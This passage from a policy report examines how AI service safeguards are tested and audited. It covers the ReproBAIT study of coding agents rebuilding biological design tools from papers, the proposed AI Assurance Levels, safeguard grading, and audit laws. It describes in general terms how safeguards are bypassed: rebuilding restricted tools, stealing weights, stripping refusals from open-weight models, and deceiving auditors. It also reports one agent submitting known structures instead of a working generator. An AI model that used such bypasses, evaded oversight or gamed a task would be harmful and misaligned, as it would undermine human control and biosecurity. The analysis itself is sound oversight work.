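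An access control can also fail to prevent misuse if someone builds their own version of the tool it protects. Suppose the vetted tier of the invented service includes a tool for designing molecules, and the account checks always refuse everyone else. A member of the public reads the developer's paper about the tool, asks an AI coding agent to build something similar, and runs it on a rented computer. Because this version runs outside the service, no request reaches the account checks and the logs contain nothing unusual. Testers could spend a year on the service and correctly report that no unauthorised person can reach the original tool.

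Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that people could use coding agents to modify or build harmful biological tools. Researchers from AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested how well agents can do this in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave four agents either the abstract or the full text of a paper about an existing tool. Each attempt had 12 hours on one graphics processor, with training data supplied but no internet access.

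The researchers chose three tools. One is closed to the public, and they withhold its name, describing it as a molecular design tool. The other two are open-source programs for designing proteins. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of building blocks for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates the shapes. The researchers scored each copy on one measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The ranges below span the four agents' average scores over three attempts.

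| Tool | With the abstract only | With the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed molecular design tool | 100.5% to 101.6% | 99.2% to 100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 67.9% to 101.0% | 76.7% to 109.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

All four agents matched the closed tool for about $13 an attempt, without the full paper. This is limited evidence against relying on restricted access, because the test measured only whether the generated molecules were chemically valid. An agent can meet that standard without matching the tool's other functions, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues stress that validity does not establish what a molecule would do in a living thing. They also could not run the closed tool themselves, so they compared the copies with the original developers' published figures.

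Some of the agents' success with ProteinMPNN may have come from memory. An AI judge found clear or suggestive signs that agents were recalling details of the original in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed tool. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, so its code may have been in the agents' training data. They would not have that advantage with a tool that its developer had kept secret.

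No agent succeeded with RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, within the 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100%, but the researchers didn't count this as a success because it had submitted a collection of known protein structures instead of a program that could generate new ones. They also ran the original developers' training code for 12 hours and got a score of zero, so the task may have been impossible within the time limit, which someone with more money and patience would not face.

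The study weakens the assumption that keeping the code private is enough. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that the safeguards around a closed tool may lose their value if people can reconstruct it from limited public information. However, the study doesn't show that people can cheaply rebuild a dangerous restricted tool.

The strength of the invented developer's account checks would then depend partly on other companies. The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. If every capable coding agent refused, rebuilding a tool would again take a skilled team. But Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, two of the four agents that matched the closed tool's score, run on models with downloadable weights, and a user can cheaply remove refusals from such models.

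Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that developers and governments consider controlling the data needed to train such tools. Their experiment can't show how well that would work, because every agent received the data at the start.

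## Assurance levels and audits proposed for AI

People can get round a developer's safeguards without touching them by building a copy of a restricted tool or by stealing the model. Suppose the invented developer guards its app and API well but keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on a server that dozens of contractors can read. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model on rented computers with no classifier, account checks or logs, even if testers had correctly reported that they found no bypass in the app.

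Brundage and colleagues treat this case as an abstraction error, the mistake of applying a finding about one part to the whole. They point out that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor can make the same mistake by examining only a company's best-behaved product, relying on a result after the configuration has changed, or assuming that components that are safe separately are safe together. In January 2026 they therefore proposed auditing whole companies, including their hardware and how staff make decisions, and grading each audit by how many of these errors it can rule out.

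### The four AI Assurance Levels

They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at each level also get the access listed for the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with classifiers on or off; an overview of the safeguards; an organisation chart; written statements from staff | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attacks, document review, a few interviews |
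| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs and training data; power to remove every safeguard; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations; extensive targeted attacks; checking that the audited model is the deployed one |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; reviewing major decisions as staff make them |
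| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring itself |

Brundage and colleagues also give an example conclusion for each level, paraphrased here, and list what the auditors could and could not detect.

| Level | Example conclusion | Can detect | Cannot detect |
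|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
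| AAL-3 | The auditors can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size | Most concealment and corner-cutting; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4 | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

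AAL-1 auditors largely take the company's word. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. An AAL-3 audit should catch most dishonesty, but Brundage and colleagues say that someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to cheat would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such people and took the idea partly from arms control, since AAL-4 audits might one day have to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

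Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but they thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

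AAL-1 is close to current practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) compares it to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues later counted that review among the first AAL-1 audits. No audit published since then seems to state its AAL, though one may have attracted little notice. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced an institute to promote frontier AI auditing. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

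### How AALs differ from EALs

An EAL describes how a product was examined, whereas an AAL is meant to describe how a company was examined, although at AAL-1 the auditors look at only one system and the decisions around it. The wider scope removes a weakness of the Common Criteria, which let developers leave an awkward feature out of the security target. An AAL-3 auditor could examine the invented service's old API even if the developer had not mentioned it. But a certifier can state exactly which version of a smart card the laboratory examined, and an auditor cannot do the same for a company because companies don't have numbered versions.

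AALs also depend much more than EALs on whether the auditor could detect a lie by the developer. Higher EALs make lying harder, because the laboratory reads source code and repeats more of the developer's tests, but they don't grade the evaluators' ability to find a hidden second product. This is a greater concern with AI services than with smart cards, which a suspicious customer can take to another laboratory. A customer of an online service can't inspect the model that answers, and the developer can replace it in seconds.

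The most serious gap in the AALs is the lack of an attack scale. Brundage and colleagues ask for "limited" attacks at AAL-1 and "extensive" ones at AAL-2, so one AAL-2 auditor might spend 100 hours attacking a classifier and another 2,000. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. If auditors found the hypothetical 20-point attack on the vetted tier, they would have to decide for themselves whether it mattered, whereas a Common Criteria evaluator would use the AVA_VAN level to decide. An AAL therefore indicates how much the auditors saw and how far they trusted the company, but not what kind of attacker the safeguards can withstand.

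### The invented claim at AAL-1 and AAL-2

The three weeks in the invented claim would be long enough for AAL-1. The 300 hours may not be, since at the estimated price they would cost $1,000 to $2,000 each, which suggests that Brundage and colleagues have more work in mind. The laboratory would also have needed several versions of the model, a switch for the classifier, and information about the developer's staff and decisions. With all that, it might have written:

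> "In three weeks, with API access to the current model and two earlier versions, we found no technique that met our definition of a bypass. With the classifier off, the current model answered 340 of our 2,000 prompts. The developer told us that the app and the API are the only routes to the model. We did not check this."

The second sentence would be new and useful because it shows how much of the protection comes from the classifier. The third would be wrong because the service has three other routes, but AAL-1 auditors could easily accept it.

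At AAL-2, the auditors would spend months on the service. They would read samples of the logs, ask for records of past incidents, and interview the people who designed the service and those who run it. One of them would probably mention the large customer that still uses the old API, or the complaints that led an engineer to release batch answers when the classifier fails. AAL-2 auditors should detect basic security failures, so they would have a good chance of noticing that dozens of contractors can read the weights. They could still miss the staff console if it fell outside their sample.

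A buyer would not necessarily learn from either audit how long a skilled person needs to defeat the classifier. The auditors would have to run timed attacks and publish the results to show this.

### Grading the safeguards themselves

An AAL grades the auditor's confidence. A regulator might also want a grade for the protection the safeguards provide. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sketches one.

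The report recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards in different tiers or on different platforms. The invented developer would need at least six verdicts, one for each combination of route and tier, and these could reasonably differ. For example, the vetted tier needs a more permissive classifier, and GovAI recommends pairing such access with extra oversight. That classifier might be adequate if staff watched the vetted accounts closely.

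The GovAI report finds that today's evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover all the other layers, which include access controls and monitoring after release. The timed attacks by AISI and Anthropic's bounty participants fit this description, since most targeted classifiers. An evaluation with the same focus would not examine two of the invented service's three safeguards.

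Developers would also report how often their safeguards refuse harmless requests, how easily people can bypass them, and how well the model performs after a bypass. Performance after a bypass matters because a technique that gets past the classifier but makes the model's answers much worse is less dangerous than one that leaves them intact.

GovAI's composite "safeguard levels" would combine the results for all the layers into a judgement about whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of attacker. That judgement depends heavily on how the results are combined. Suppose a classifier and account checks each score 4 out of 5, while log monitoring scores 1. The average of 3 may be fair if the attacker is an amateur whom the classifier would stop anyway. But it overstates the protection against an expert who needs three weeks to defeat the classifier and will have that time if nobody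 is watching the logs. The framework is preliminary and has not been formally peer reviewed, so developers can't yet claim a safeguard level with a settled meaning.

### Certificates that cover something else

Some AI companies advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. The certificate means that an auditor found such a system in operation, but not that anyone attacked the safeguards. In principle, the invented developer could pass with a weak classifier after carefully assessing the risk, recording its reasons for accepting it, and naming the manager responsible.

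AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, is closer to a product test. It calls for outside specialists to test, at least every three months, how an agent handles hostile inputs and whether it produces harmful answers, makes things up or misuses its tools. That schedule suits software that changes often. But AIUC-1 has no equivalent of the attack potential scale, so two certified agents may have faced testers of very different skill, and a buyer would need the test report to find out.

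The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents. This could encourage accurate assessment, because insurers lose money if they wrongly treat a dangerous agent as safe. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could also offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. But the incentive only extends to losses that the policy covers, and no ordinary policy would cover the damage from a biological weapon.

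### What auditors can see

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate before granting more access. An auditor with access to the weights could leak them, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information.

Brundage and colleagues recommend methods that other industries use to protect sensitive material, such as having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer can see the questions, it can train its model on them, and the next audit will measure very little. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to try out a secure environment that protects both sides' information, but so far only on small systems that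 no customer uses.

Auditors at the higher levels should also look for signs that the company has left something out, for example by comparing its private documents with its public ones. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. In the invented case, refusing to show the list of scheduled jobs would count against the developer. At present, the laboratory would probably test something else and might not mention the refusal.

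### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and can't adapt to new models as quickly as private firms. Private auditing also prevents one institution from controlling all oversight of AI, which matters if people distrust the government of the day. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive records for a fee without routinely leaking them.

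The best-known objections to audits also come from finance. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had approved their accounts, and Brundage and colleagues cite both as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the regulator had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

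The basic safeguard proposed for an auditor's independence is that the fee must not depend on the result. Its proposers recognise that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15% and at least eleven to stay below 10%. There may be too few frontier developers for several specialist auditors to stay below these limits, although auditors could also take on other kinds of client.

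The argument that governments can't keep up seems weaker for testing than for auditing whole companies. Testers at AISI, a government body, have been good at finding bypasses. But testing classifiers is a much smaller job than following every major decision at several companies for years, and a government seems unlikely to hire enough people for that kind of auditing soon.

Who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters more than whether the auditor works for the state. A regulator could assign private auditors and recover the cost from developers, so that auditors wouldn't have to please the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the company to pay at AAL-3, and want progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026. The company can still pay at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels that are practical for now.

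The funding of organisations that promote auditing also raises questions. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with its own standard, could profit from greater demand for audits. The employees may want more scrutiny of their employers, which is how Brundage explains their donations.

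### When a finding expires

An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company handles incidents, but it is a poor fit for a classifier. If the hypothetical developer adjusts its classifier's threshold every week, a January audit will be about 50 adjustments out of date by the end of the year.

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year and review training runs and releases as they happen, while software would continuously monitor the API's behaviour and settings. Each certificate would state the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change.

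This is stricter than the EUCC, which lets the existing certificate stand after a minor change. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have established ways to judge whether an error is large enough to matter, but the AI industry has no agreed equivalent. A small change of threshold might let through one extra harmful answer in a million or open up a whole category of requests, and often only testing will show which. A rule that suspended the certificate after every change would give the developer a reason to delay useful repairs.

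### What laws and agreements require

As of December 2026, none of the main laws and agreements on AI audits specifies a depth of testing comparable to an AAL or AVA_VAN level.

| Measure | What it requires | From when | Does it fix a depth of testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large frontier developers | 2028 | No; the auditor must describe the methods used |
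| California SB 813 | State selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", whose use is voluntary | State to act by 2028 | No; working groups will help identify standards |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors | 2029 | No |
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art evaluation of the riskiest general-purpose models, with outside evaluators in many cases | August 2025, for developers that signed | No graded level |
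| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed September 2026; voluntary | None in its reported terms |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes an audit requirement that Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes as the first in the United States. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards. An auditor then checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework.

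This lets the developer decide much of the audit's depth. A developer that promised and delivered two weeks of outside testing a year could presumably get a favourable audit report. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these give little guidance on how hard to attack a classifier. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so readers may at least learn how deep the audit went. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, which protects secrets but makes it harder for a second auditor to check the work.

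The act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It also lets the state charge developers for administering the law, and a similar levy could pay for state-assigned auditors. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for each later violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first penalty is no more than Brundage and colleagues' starting estimate for an AAL-2 audit, and at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

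California's two laws focus more on auditors than on audits. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must by January 2028 set up a system for selecting and regulating independent verification organizations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. An earlier draft came closer to creating grades. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new commission would have written "minimum" standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for systems that went substantially further. The final law dropped the commission.

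From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits covered by AB 1405 in California. The summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that auditors must sign and date their reports and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. It doesn't mention a cooling-off period afterwards, which Brundage and colleagues recommend. A registration number would show a buyer of the invented service that the laboratory was on the state's list, but not how long it had spent on the work.

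Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they should use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, but there are exceptions, for instance if a model is about as safe as one already assessed. Fortune reports that some people read the act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. For most of the high-risk uses on the act's list, including deciding on loans, the provider carries out the "conformity assessment" itself, so Fortune overstates the requirement when it says that such uses need an external one.

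The White House accord has the least legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that leading technology companies had signed it. The signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to appoint external auditors, but nobody can enforce that promise in court.

The Illinois act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For the invented claim, this ban may matter more than the audit. If "found no bypass" referred to biological weapons, and the developer knew that the laboratory had ignored forty partial bypasses, the state's attorney general might have a case. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that had honestly misunderstood its laboratory's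 report would probably escape a penalty.
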